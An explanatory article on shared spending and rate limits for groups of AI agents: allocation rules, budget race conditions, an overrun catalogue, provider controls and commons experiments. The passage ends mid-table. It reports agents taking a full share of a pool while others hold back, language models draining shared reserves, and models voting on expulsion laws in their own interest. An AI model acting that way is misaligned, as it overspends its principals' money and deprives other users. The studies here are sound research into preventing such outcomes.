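# Shared resource limits for groups of AI agents

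## What a shared limit is and what it has to decide

A shared resource limit, or collective cap, is the most that a group of AI agents may together take from one finite supply. That supply, or pool, can be money, computing time, the requests a model provider accepts per minute, or the losses an owner will tolerate. Operating systems and computer networks have rationed capacity among many users for decades. Agents bring the same problem into ordinary offices, because one person's instruction can now start a group of programs that spend money without further approval.

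A limit on each agent does not limit the group's total. Ten agents with $5 each can spend $50, and if each of them starts ten more with the same allowance, the total rises to $550. A limit on the group does not settle how the agents divide it, so one agent can use it all before the others start. *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 overruns in deployed agent systems.

### How an agent uses up resources

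The agents are language models running in a loop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, divide each pass through the loop into planning a step, acting through a tool and observing the outcome. Each pass takes at least one call to the model, and providers usually charge for calls by the token, a unit of text about the size of a short word. The action may also cost money, such as a search fee, an hour's server rental or the price of a purchase. It may also start another agent, called a sub-agent, with its own loop. The principal, the person or organisation for whom all these agents act, pays for everything.

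Calls tend to get more expensive as the work proceeds, because the agent's software sends the accumulated history to the model again each time. If the model reads L tokens on the first call and g more on each later call than on the one before, it reads nL + gn(n − 1)/2 tokens over n calls. With L at 2,000 and g at 1,000, it reads 65,000 tokens over ten calls and 230,000 over twenty. Providers discount text that the model has read before, but Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that the discounted rereading was still the largest item in the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

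Nobody knows beforehand how many passes a task will take. Bai and colleagues gave eight models 500 real software faults to repair, four times each. When a model repeated the same repair, its most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases runs on the same task differed thirtyfold. Accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and in the expensive runs the agent often opened and edited the same files over and over. Human judgement of difficulty was also a poor guide to token use. Of the repairs that experts expected to take under fifteen minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average repair they expected to take over an hour. The models were poor at predicting their own use too. Their estimates were systematically too low, and their correlation with the true figures was 0.39 at most.

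Forecasts improve once a run is under way. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and again found that token consumption varied more than tenfold between runs of the same task. It introduced a predictor that revises its estimate after every call. Before a run started, the predictor was on average slightly worse than the best competing method, but after calls had completed, its error was about 28 percent smaller. In a replay of recorded runs, budgets that followed the revised forecasts used 21.3 percent fewer tokens than fixed budgets, and as many runs finished. Dividing the pool once, at the start, therefore means relying on forecasts when they are least accurate.

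### Pools that refill and pools that run out

Suppose three agents draw on a pool of 100 units. Agent A needs 10 units for its task, B needs 30 and C needs 80, for a total of 120. If the pool refills with another 100 units every minute, the agents only have to wait for the missing 20. If the 100 units are the budget for a month, at least one task stays unfinished until the month ends or the principal pays more.

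Both kinds of pool appear in *Rate limits*, the page where the AI company Anthropic sets out how much customers may use its Claude models. Customers on the lowest standard tier may spend $500 a calendar month, with separate limits on requests and tokens per minute. An agent that exceeds a per-minute limit normally gets an error that gives the number of seconds to wait. An agent that hits the monthly cap gets the same type of error with no waiting time, and every further attempt fails until the first of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. Automatic retrying therefore makes sense for a refilling pool but is useless for an exhausted one.

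A refilling pool is usually implemented as a token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits, not units of text. The bucket gains permits at a steady rate up to a maximum. A request goes through and uses up the permits it needs if the bucket holds enough of them; otherwise it is refused and uses none. If a bucket holds at most 100 permits and gains 10 a minute, the agents can take 100 at once when it is full and 10 a minute after that. Over any t minutes, they can take at most 100 + 10t. If the bucket holds 12 permits and B asks for 30, B must wait 1.8 minutes, provided no other agent takes any in the meantime. The maximum sets the largest burst and the refill rate sets the long-run average, and an operator can choose the two separately.

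### What the cap counts

Anyone setting a shared limit for a group of agents has to decide what to count, how to divide the limit among them, where and when to check the total, and what to do with an agent that reaches the limit.

The same run can have very different sizes depending on how its tokens are counted. Anthropic's *Task budgets* gives the example of a short job with three model requests, in which the client sends about 20,800 tokens in total and the model generates 15,000. The task budget falls by only 19,000, because it counts each piece of text once, however often the client sends it again. A cap on cumulative input and output would count about 35,800 tokens for the same work, nearly twice as many. Docker's *Budget*, the manual page for a tool that runs groups of agents, describes a cap of this kind.

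What a cap leaves out matters more. Docker's money limit counts only models with a known price, so a privately hosted model adds nothing to the total unless the user enters a price for it. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates a spending cap for Anthropic's hosted agents that covers model tokens at list price, including those of sub-agents, but not anything the agent buys from a shop. Leaving out sub-agents does the most damage. Docker points out that if each sub-agent had a fresh allowance, a run could spend N times its maximum by starting N of them. Docker therefore has agents that name the same budget draw on one sum.

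### Dividing the pool

Many companies set a limit for each person. Uber set a monthly cap of $1,500 per employee (Landymore, 2026, *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*), and Apple cut some engineers' daily budgets from $300 to $200 (Pandey, 2026, *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use*). Limits can also differ by group. For example, Anthropic shows administrators how to set a limit of $500 a month for every developer and add a limit of $100 a day for contractors. Such caps are easy to explain, but they limit the company's total only while headcount stays the same, and they don't transfer unused allowances to people who have run out.

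How much each of the three agents gets depends on the rule. Under first come, first served, the order of arrival decides. If C comes first, it takes 80 units and leaves 20 for A and B, which together need 40. Fixed thirds protect the small agents by reserving 33⅓ units for each agent. But A uses only 10 units and B uses 30, so nearly 27 go unused while C gets less than half of what it needs. Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos (2022) note in *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* that the waste from fixed shares can be arbitrarily large.

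Max-min fairness avoids the waste. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, and gives nobody more than they ask for. It works like filling three glasses from a jug at the same speed. When each glass holds 10 units, A is full and 70 units are left in the jug. B and C keep filling equally until B is full at 30. The last 30 units go to C, which ends with 60.

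| Rule | A (needs 10) | B (needs 30) | C (needs 80) | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (C, then A, then B) | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| Fixed thirds | 10 | 30 | 33⅓ | 26⅔ |
| Max-min fairness | 10 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

One way to spoil this result is to count each sub-agent as a separate claimant. If C hands its work to eight sub-agents that need 10 units each, there are now ten claimants and each gets 10 units. C's task then gets 80 units in total, while B drops from 30 to 10. The remedy is to count by root task, which means the original task together with every sub-agent that any agent starts for it.

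The other problem is that max-min fairness treats 60 units as giving C three quarters of the value of its full request. Fikioris and colleagues assume this in their model, where each unit is worth the same up to the user's demand. Many agent tasks don't work this way. If C's report is worthless until it is finished, its 60 units are wasted, and it might have been better to serve A and C in full and let B wait.

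Starvation occurs when an agent with a legitimate need gets almost nothing, or waits indefinitely, because others hold the pool. Suppose the pool refills to 100 units each minute, C always arrives first with a new task that needs 80, and A follows with one that needs 10. B needs 30 units at once but finds only 10 left each minute, so it waits forever. Large requests can starve too. In the token bucket that gains 10 units a minute, a steady stream of requests for 10 units keeps the level from ever reaching the 80 that C needs.

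### Checking the total

How well a cap works depends on when it is checked. Microsoft objects to monthly caps because they act on a total known only after the run that overspent has finished. Docker and Anthropic check more often, between an agent's steps, but neither interrupts a step in progress. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent with a cap of $0.10 stopped at $0.12. The extra two cents are overshoot, or consumption beyond the cap, and Docker advises users to leave some headroom for it.

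With several agents, the overshoot can multiply. Suppose 90 of the 100 units have been used. Agents A, B and C read the counter at the same moment, see 10 units left, and each start a step that uses 10. The total ends at 120, although every agent checked. A reservation system prevents this by deducting the expected usage before a step begins and correcting the figure afterwards. A's reservation then takes the last 10 units, and the system refuses B and C. Anthropic does something similar with its limit on input tokens per minute, estimating each request's usage at the start and later adjusting it to the true number. Because agents' usage is so hard to forecast, a reservation may be too small, which lets the overshoot return, or too large, which leaves units idle that another agent could have used.

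Designers also have to decide where to check the limit. A single counter records every withdrawal, but every agent has to consult it. Three separate gates that each admit up to 100 units may let through 300 in total. Giving each gate a third of the limit prevents this but can leave units idle, as fixed shares do.

Limits at different levels can also overlap. Anthropic lets a customer with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute restrict one department to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for everyone else. If two departments each have a limit of 30,000, the organisation's limit of 40,000 still applies, so neither department is guaranteed its full 30,000.

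### Refusals, and caps that only warn

A hard cap blocks the action that would exceed the limit or, in systems that check between steps, the action after the one that exceeded it. What happens next varies. Docker ends the run, and the user has to edit the settings to allow more. In Avilla's example, the agent pauses with its files and conversation intact. By then it had made eleven tool calls and spent twelve cents, but had not started writing its market survey. Once Avilla raised the cap to $5, the agent resumed from the same point and finished the survey at a total cost of $1.83. If the cap had ended the run, the first twelve cents would have been wasted. When several agents share a pool, designers must also decide whether a paused agent keeps its claim on units it has reserved but not spent.

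A soft cap only triggers a warning or a request that the agent use less. Anthropic's task budgets show the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can wrap up its work in an orderly way. Anthropic calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap" because the model may exceed the budget when stopping would do more harm than finishing. The company recommends also setting a hard limit on each response.

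A soft cap has a further weakness for a group because it depends on everyone's restraint. Suppose all three agents receive a warning that demand exceeds supply by 20 units. A makes do with 5, B makes do with 15, and C still takes its full 80. The total is 100, so the cap has held, but C has given up nothing. C is free-riding, which means taking from the pool while leaving the restraint to others.

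### One principal or rival principals

When all three agents work for one principal, C has no reason of its own to cheat. The principal can decide that C's task matters most, take units from B, or cancel a task altogether. The difficulty is mostly information and bookkeeping. C may report in good faith that it needs 40 units and turn out to need 80, the kind of underestimate that Bai and colleagues measured. The reported demands then add up to 80, all three agents start, and C runs out of units halfway through a job that the principal might not have started if it had known how many units the job needed. Having a common principal also doesn't by itself make agents limit their use. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents in one organisation with a daily pool of credits. Each agent draws freely because that advances its own task, the credits run out well before the reset, and even the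 agents that used little have to stop.

Rival principals may misreport their agents' needs, and how much this matters depends on the allocation rule. If the pool were split in proportion to stated needs, C could double its claim to 160 and raise its share from about 67 units to 80, leaving less for A and B. Under max-min fairness, C would gain nothing by the same lie, since it gets 60 whether it asks for 80 or 160. B could get 45 units by asking for 60, but it can use only 30, so the lie would take 15 units from C without helping B. A rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting its needs. Max-min fairness is strategyproof for fixed demands, as Fikioris and colleagues note, though it can lose this property when demands change and the rule takes earlier allocations into account. It also doesn't protect against a principal that enters the same agent under eight names.

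Reid and colleagues argue that an organisation that configures its agents to limit their use of a shared resource will soon lose out to competitors that do not, so they want the shared system itself to enforce quotas or prices. They also warn that an owner can misjudge whether all the agents in a system are its own. For example, a company may run every agent on its side of a customer service desk, but the customer may send one too.

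## Budget overruns in deployed agent systems

The independent researcher Sajjad Khan collected the 63 overruns in *Token Budgets* from GitHub, where programmers publish code and report faults in it. Most of the software was free, but the people running it paid for the model calls.

### The catalogue of 63 overruns

Khan searched the fault reports of agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents, for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Each framework had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, and either offered a budget setting or had already drawn a complaint about runaway cost. Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports, which came from 21 frameworks and dated from 2023 to 2026. The 110 reports consist of 63 confirmed overruns, 28 cases in which a maintainer acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a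 control and 5 borderline cases.

In the largest loss, one user unintentionally spent about $2,150. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because of a fault in how it compressed its history. Developers often fixed a fault within a day or two of the report, but Khan found no case in which they had prevented overruns before a user had lost money.

Khan sorted all 110 cases, not just the 63, into eight groups by cause:

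| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agent kept retrying or repeating a step | 27 |
| Users could not see the true cost | 22 |
| The text sent to the model kept growing | 13 |
| Stored data multiplied the cost | 13 |
| The framework had no working overall budget | 12 |
| An agent delegated work to others, and together they overspent | 11 |
| The framework silently dropped settings meant for the model provider | 6 |
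| Images or other media inflated the input | 6 |

In one case, a single image converted to text came to 254,201 tokens. In another, a component that only observed an agent's work used up to 2 million tokens in one call.

These counts are approximate. A second person sorted the cases independently and agreed only moderately with the first about the causes (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement). Some cases fit two groups. For example, one user wanted to turn off retries after a timeout, but the framework ignored the setting, so the case is both a retry loop and a dropped setting.

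Agreement was much higher, at 0.84, on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. This supports the figure of 63 only indirectly, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from other cases in a second grouping that cannot be derived from those labels.

The catalogue also cannot show how common overruns are, because Khan selected projects partly for having them. As a check, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for failures and found likely overruns in 12. Only one person coded that sample, and it does not measure what share of users were affected. Both samples leave out closed commercial platforms, whose fault reports are private.

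### The delegation race

The 11 delegation cases are the most relevant to shared limits. In these cases, several agents read the same balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Suppose a group has spent $9 of its $10 cap. The main agent then starts five sub-agents at once, and each needs one model call that will cost $0.80.

1. The first sub-agent reads the counter, finds $1 left and sends its request to the model.
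2. While it waits for the reply, the program lets the second sub-agent run. The counter still shows $9 spent, because the program records a cost only when the reply arrives. The second sub-agent therefore also finds $1 left and sends its request.
3. The other three do the same.
4. The five replies arrive, each adds $0.80 to the counter, and the total reaches $13.

If a group has R left in its budget and each of its n sub-agents spends c, the group exceeds its cap by nc − R. For example, if $1 is left and each sub-agent spends $0.80, five sub-agents would exceed the cap by $3 and ten would exceed it by $7.

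Each sub-agent read the counter correctly, so checking more often would not help. Reservations prevent the race only if the program checks the balance and sets the money aside in one indivisible step. Programmers do this with a lock, which makes the other sub-agents wait while one uses the counter. The first sub-agent reserves $0.80, bringing the total to $9.80, and the program refuses the other four because only $0.20 is left. The first sub-agent releases the lock before it calls the model, so several calls can still run at the same time when the budget covers them all.

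Khan reproduced the race with three sub-agents that called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time. Each call cost $0.00023, and the versions with reservations set aside $0.00031 per call. Khan ran each version 30 times.

| Version | Cap | Calls admitted | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python counter, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python counter, lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
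| Rust counter, lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unlocked counter failed in every run, and the three alternative designs never failed. The locked Rust counter spent only 1 unit because Khan gave it a much shorter prompt. Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's answers, so the 30 runs repeat a single demonstration and do not give a failure rate for real systems. The unlocked counter overshoots only when the three calls together cost more than the cap, so a developer who tests it with a high cap will not notice the fault.

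The safe versions also did less work than the budget allowed. Two calls would have cost 46 units, under the cap of 60, but the locked counters admitted only one because two reservations came to 62. Splitting the 60 units in advance gave each sub-agent 20, less than any of them needed to reserve, so none could make a call.

Khan's remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each value. Khan defined the budget as a value that a program cannot copy, so code that spends from it or hands it to a sub-agent loses the original. Khan wrote the race in Rust in three ways, and the compiler rejected all three. A programmer using Rust therefore learns of the mistake before the program runs, while one using Python may not learn of it until the bill arrives.

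Compile-time checking does not improve on a counter that is already correct. With a single agent, a four-line Python counter stayed under the cap in all 30 runs, as did the Rust version. So did Agent Contracts, which divides one budget among cooperating agents and checks it while the program runs. None of the 21 frameworks uses Rust, and its compiler cannot protect a budget that several machines share.

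### Reserving money before the cost is known

The reliability of a reservation depends on the accuracy of its cost estimate. On Ethereum, a blockchain that charges for computation, a program's operations have set costs that can be worked out beforehand. The cost of a model call can't be worked out exactly in advance, because the provider counts the input with its own software and the length of the answer depends on what the model writes.

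Many tools therefore count usage after the call. Khan compared five of them on a task that made an agent retry repeatedly, with a cap of $0.02, and all five exceeded the cap in 30 of 30 runs. Three limited the number of steps, which is a poor limit on spending when some steps cost far more than others. The other two tracked money but updated the total only when a call returned, so they allowed the call that broke the cap. Khan's reserving version never exceeded the cap.

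A reserving cap B limits the sum of S, the money already spent, and R, the total of all open reservations. The program admits a new call with reservation r only if S + R + r ≤ B. When the call ends at a true cost of c, R falls by r and S rises by c. If c never exceeds r, S + R can never exceed B, however many agents are running.

To keep c below r, the program has to reserve for the worst case. Khan's standard method estimates the input generously from the size of the request and assumes that the answer will be as long as the settings allow. It typically reserves four to six times the real cost. Over 5,190 calls, the average was 6.2 times and the median 2.5, so the multiple must have been far higher for some calls than for the rest.

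Reserving money for each call protects the total budget but can starve some agents, because other agents cannot use the unspent part of a reservation until the call ends. Suppose a group has $10 and every call reserves $1 but costs $0.20. The budget would pay for fifty calls, but only ten can run at once. An eleventh agent has to wait, even though $8 will be free again when those calls end. If the first ten agents start their next calls as soon as their last ones end, the eleventh may get nothing until the budget is gone.

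A milder problem occurred when Khan added reservations to Rig, a Rust framework in production use. Four sub-agents drew on a shared cap of $0.05 in order of arrival and made 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. They stayed within the cap, spending $0.04 in total, but one sub-agent made more than five times as many calls as another.

Better cost estimates free up money by reducing how much the program reserves for each call. If the program first has the provider count the input, the reservation falls to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the real cost, but each call takes about 0.9 to 1.7 seconds longer, which is a substantial delay for an agent that makes hundreds of short calls.

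Models that reason before they answer make the worst case harder to calculate. Providers charge for the reasoning even when they do not show it, and Khan reports that it can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. According to Khan, the usual output limit does not apply to these hidden tokens. If that is so, c can exceed r and the guarantee fails. Khan recommends using the provider's separate limit on reasoning as the main control. At $15 per million tokens, for example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens adds at most about 1.5 cents to a call, which the program can include in the reservation.

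Settling the account afterwards depends on the provider's usage figures, which can be wrong. Users of Pydantic AI, one of the 21 frameworks, reported several cases of missing or incorrect figures. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half the true usage, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded the cap. When the provider reported only a fifth of the true usage, every session exceeded the cap, by an average of 138 percent. Comparing the records with the real bill after every third call cut the average overshoot to 23 percent.

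If a program crashes between the call and the settlement, it cannot determine whether it has spent the money. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that records each intended action before starting it. If the system crashes before it receives the result, it marks the outcome as unknown after restarting and does not simply repeat the action. If the provider offers a receipt, the system can look up what happened. A budget should keep the reservation open until the outcome is known, because releasing it earlier could let another agent spend the same money.

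### The $47,000 loop

Articles about agents repeat a story that two agents asked each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill, more than twenty times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue. Goryachev (2026), in *When Two AI Agents Talk to Each Other for Eleven Days*, calls this "a real documented incident", but the sourcing is weak.

Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups covered in November 2025. RapidFlow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* identifies Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the post. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* gives the fullest summary and attributes the account to the company GetOnStack.

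By this account, GetOnStack had four agents researching market data. One asked another for help, the second asked the first to clarify, and neither had any way to end the exchange. Nobody had set a maximum number of turns or an alert for rising costs. The weekly bill rose from $127 to $891, then $6,240, then $18,400 before the team stopped the agents.

Those four figures add up to $25,658. Neither ZenML nor Anhaia explains the other $21,342 or provides an invoice or a log. GetOnStack had a commercial interest in the story because it was developing a platform with built-in spending limits for agents. ZenML warns that the account is promotional.

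Retellings have added detail. Anhaia points out that the Medium post mentions only four agents, while Tech Startups gives each a role. But Anhaia's own account also includes an unsourced message in which one agent asks the other to "please clarify section 3.2".

The $47,000 is therefore one company's unverified figure. The fault is believable, because repeated steps are the largest group in Khan's catalogue. A budget for the whole task would have stopped the exchange, whatever the two agents were discussing. A limit on the size of each message would not have, because every message could be small.

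### Limits in current products

Some companies could not stop a runaway agent while it was running. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey of 107 companies. Thirty percent relied on caps or throttling built into their platform and 25 percent had built their own gateway to intercept runaway agents, but 21 percent only reviewed the spending afterwards.

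The built-in controls differ in scope. OpenAI's *Spend limits* and Anthropic's documentation cover customers who call models directly, while Docker's budgets apply to a single session with a group of agents. Snowflake's *Cortex Agents shared resource budgets* describes monthly limits for teams that share an agent on the company's data platform.

| Provider | What only warns | What stops spending | Delay |
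|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Spend alerts | A hard limit, which refuses requests | Short; no figure |
| Anthropic | Email notifications | A spend limit, which refuses requests | No figure |
| Docker | A display that turns amber, then red | A budget, which ends the run | Until the current turn ends |
| Snowflake | An action that sends an alert | An action that removes access | Up to two or eight hours |

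Some budget limits do not stop spending on their own. OpenAI's monthly limit blocks requests only if the customer also switches on "Enforce a hard limit". Older advice may not mention this setting. *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an earlier description of project budgets that said requests would continue after the budget ran out. Snowflake's customers have to write the actions that enforce a budget themselves. They might send an alert at 80 percent of the budget and withdraw the team's access at 100 percent. They can also restore access for selected users and set a second stop at 200 percent.

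When a limit stops an agent, the agent's software needs to identify which limit it was. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for the customer's organisation limit, the project limit, the ceiling OpenAI assigns and an empty prepaid balance. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* explains that in Claude Tag, a product that lets Claude work in a company's Slack channels, the person who asked for the work gets a message that Claude could not finish it.

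All four providers apply every nested limit, and the first one reached takes effect. A team may therefore not get its full allowance, as with Anthropic's per-minute limits. In an example from Snowflake, an agent has a budget of 1,000 credits, of which the finance department may use up to 500. If other teams use 900 credits and finance uses 100, finance loses access with 400 credits of its allowance unspent. Docker goes further and ends the whole run when one budget is exhausted, even if other agents in the run still have money in theirs.

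The limits also differ in what they cover. A Docker budget covers one session, so a user who opens ten sessions with a $5 budget can spend $50. Anthropic lets companies divide their usage into workspaces for different teams or purposes. A limit on the default workspace may miss some usage, including sessions of the agents that Anthropic hosts, although that usage still counts toward the company's overall limit. Claude Tag measures spending at list price, so a company with a 20 percent discount would reach a $1,000 limit when it owed $800.

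Delay matters most at Snowflake, which may take up to eight hours to act after a team exceeds its budget, or two hours with a faster setting. A team with a budget of 500 credits that uses 50 an hour could overspend by 400 in eight hours. The overshoot is much smaller in Docker's example of a stopped run, which spent $0.0312 against a limit of $0.03. OpenAI says only that spending can slightly exceed the limit while the change takes effect across its systems.

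The cost of a late stop depends on how fast the agents spend. In the last week of the GetOnStack story, the bill grew by about $110 an hour, so stopping eight hours late would have added roughly $880. A hundred agents each spending at that rate would add $88,000 in the same time.

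## Experiments in which AI agents share a pool without an enforced limit

Several research groups have given agents a shared pool and let them decide how much to take. Agents may overuse such a pool because they knowingly free-ride, or because they fail to foresee the group's total requests. An enforced cap would prevent overuse in both cases. Without one, better planning could correct poor foresight, but free-riders would need a reason to hold back.

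### Draining a pool that regrows

In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, a group of language-model agents fishes in one lake. After each round, the remaining fish multiply, up to the lake's capacity, but the fishery collapses if the stock falls below a threshold. Most groups failed to preserve the resource, as Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues note in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026).

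Agents can empty the lake within a few rounds by catching slightly too much. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) describes a version in which five agents start with 100 units of fish. If the stock is S and the agents together catch H, the next round starts with 2(S − H), or with the lake's capacity if that is smaller. If each agent catches 10 units per round, they can fish forever. If each catches 12, the stock falls from 100 to 80 and then to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third round.

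Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested newer models on a shared reserve of electricity. Each run had four copies of one model, each managing electricity for one user who had spare power by day and a shortage at night. After using its own daytime surplus, each agent was still 2.75 kilowatt-hours short, so the four needed 11 from the reserve every round. The reserve started at 30 kilowatt-hours and could hold at most 60. When it held S, it regrew by rS(1 − S/60) per round, which is greatest when the reserve is half full and zero when it is empty. Changing r made the electricity more or less scarce.

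Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply going throughout the run. The instructions included a warning that heavy use could reduce the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but no request to preserve it. The agents could not communicate and did not know the run would last 24 rounds. The table shows how far below half full the reserve was on average, over ten runs for each model and setting.

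| Peak regrowth per round (need: 11) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as it could regrow what they needed. In the scarcest setting, the agents practically emptied the reserve in 29 of 30 runs, on average between rounds 14 and 20. They then had to buy power from the grid, which they had been instructed to limit. Yet at full capacity, the four agents needed only 1.83 kilowatt-hours more than the reserve could regrow, or about 0.46 each, which is less than 5 percent of an agent's nightly demand of 10.

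Selfishness alone does not explain why the language models drained the reserve under scarcity. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that agents who cared only about their own supply, and valued each later round 5 percent less than the one before, would preserve the reserve in every setting because each would need it later. At a discount of 10 percent per round, such agents would drain it under scarcity, much as the models did. The difference in patience is large, since power ten rounds ahead is worth 60 percent as much as power now at the lower discount and 35 percent at the higher one. The calculation covers only simple strategies that use the same fractions every round. It also cannot show whether the models planned too little, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to coordinate.

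When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort, Gemini improved but GPT and Grok did not. In the scarcest setting, Gemini's average shortfall dropped from 45.5 to 10.2 percent. Its incentives had not changed, which suggests that poor foresight caused much of its overuse.

### Larger groups

Free-riding becomes more tempting as a group grows, because each agent bears a smaller part of the damage it does. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this with a game in which each agent takes either half or all of its equal share of a stock. The stock recovers fully if everyone takes half, but nothing is left to regrow if everyone takes a full share. An agent that takes its full share while the rest take half removes an extra 12.5 percent of the stock in a group of 4, but only 0.8 percent in a group of 64.

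Willis and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies, some for selfish users and some for users who cared about the group. The models then turned the strategies into programs, which played the game. This avoids the expense of calling a model for every move of every agent, which makes large groups affordable. But a program can't rethink its strategy in the middle of a game as a live agent might.

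In one test, 512 simulated users tended to copy the model and attitude of others who had earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of 4 achieved 91 percent of the possible welfare and groups of 64 achieved 15 percent, on a scale from the worst to the best total the game allows. In the small groups, 56 percent of users had the group-minded attitude, compared with 19 percent in the large ones. Users in a small group who restrain themselves have a fair chance of playing only with others who do the same, and such groups earn enough that other users copy their members.

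Groups could also do poorly without selfish users. A group of 64 programs drawn entirely from Gemini's group-minded strategies achieved only about half the possible welfare. The corresponding strategies from Claude and GPT did well at every group size. Willis and colleagues suggest that developers inspect and test such programs before anyone uses them, which is possible because the strategy is fixed in advance.

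### Rules that agents write for themselves

Rehm let the agents in the fishery set their own limits. After each round of fishing, they could talk and propose laws written as short Python programs. Software tested each law on a copy of the lake, the agents voted, and any law with a majority applied automatically. A law could cap catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or expel an agent. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and starved if its catch and savings fell short.

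Eight models each played five games under every condition, so each figure below comes from 40 games. Rehm counted a community as surviving if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, and did not count expulsion as starvation.

| Sustainable catch (need: 35) | Survived without laws | Survived with laws |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Falls to 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

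When fish were abundant, self-made laws raised the number of games survived from 21 to 30, a gain of 22.5 percentage points. Even this gain is uncertain, because if the laws had no real effect, the chance of a difference at least this large was 3.5 percent for this comparison alone and 21 percent after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

In the harshest setting, a sustainable catch of 28 could feed only four of the five agents. The agents often foresaw this and drafted laws that would have reduced the number of agents to feed, but then voted them down. Across all three settings, laws that visibly expelled a named agent made up 16.9 percent of proposals, but only 1.6 percent of them passed, compared with 35.4 percent of catch limits. Self-interest was part of the reason. Qwen 3.5 122B voted for expulsion laws it had proposed 85 percent of the time when the test showed that another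 agent would have to leave, and 3 percent of the time when it would have to leave itself.

The way a law appeared on the ballot also affected whether it passed. Rehm took one law from a game and put different versions of it to a vote. It passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named the agent to be expelled at once, and 55 percent when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing the voters the full code did not eliminate the difference.

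Other changes to the harshest setting helped more than the right to make laws:

- Extended reasoning raised survival from 2.5 to 27.5 percent. All eleven successful communities had expelled members.
- A shared treasury of 100 units also raised survival to 27.5 percent. Ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members, because they passed laws that paid out the savings.
- Letting one agent pass laws alone raised survival to 15 percent, an improvement that could be due to chance.

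The dictator's result indicates that voting was not the only obstacle. Expulsion also had to come early enough. All 7 communities that first expelled someone by round 3 survived, compared with 1 of the 6 that waited until round 6 or later. These samples are small, and the communities that acted early may already have been doing better.

### Overloading a fixed capacity

Some pools refill completely every round, so agents cannot drain them but can still overload them. Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which programs gathering training data for AI models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some went offline.

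The standard model of this problem is the El Farol bar, which the economist W. Brian Arthur introduced in 1994. Each week, people decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if it is not too crowded. A forecast that everyone shares makes itself wrong. If everyone expects a quiet evening, for example, everyone goes and the bar is crowded. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) describes the two bad outcomes as overcrowding and wasted capacity.

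In March 2026, Johnson published *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026), an experiment in which seven agents competed for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran small language models such as GPT-2, with 124 to 410 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. A round went as follows:

1. Each model received the numbers of requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next number.
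2. A separate program added up the probabilities of all numbers within the capacity. The sum, q, was the forecast chance that there would be room.
3. The agent requested access with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p was its disposition. An agent with p = 1 followed the forecast and one with p = 0 did the opposite. If q was 0.8, the follower requested access 80 percent of the time and the contrarian 20 percent.
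4. If the requests fitted within the capacity, those who had made one gained a point and the others lost one. If there were too many requests, those who had held back gained the point.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Dispositions adapt to results | Agents form groups |
|---|---|---|---|
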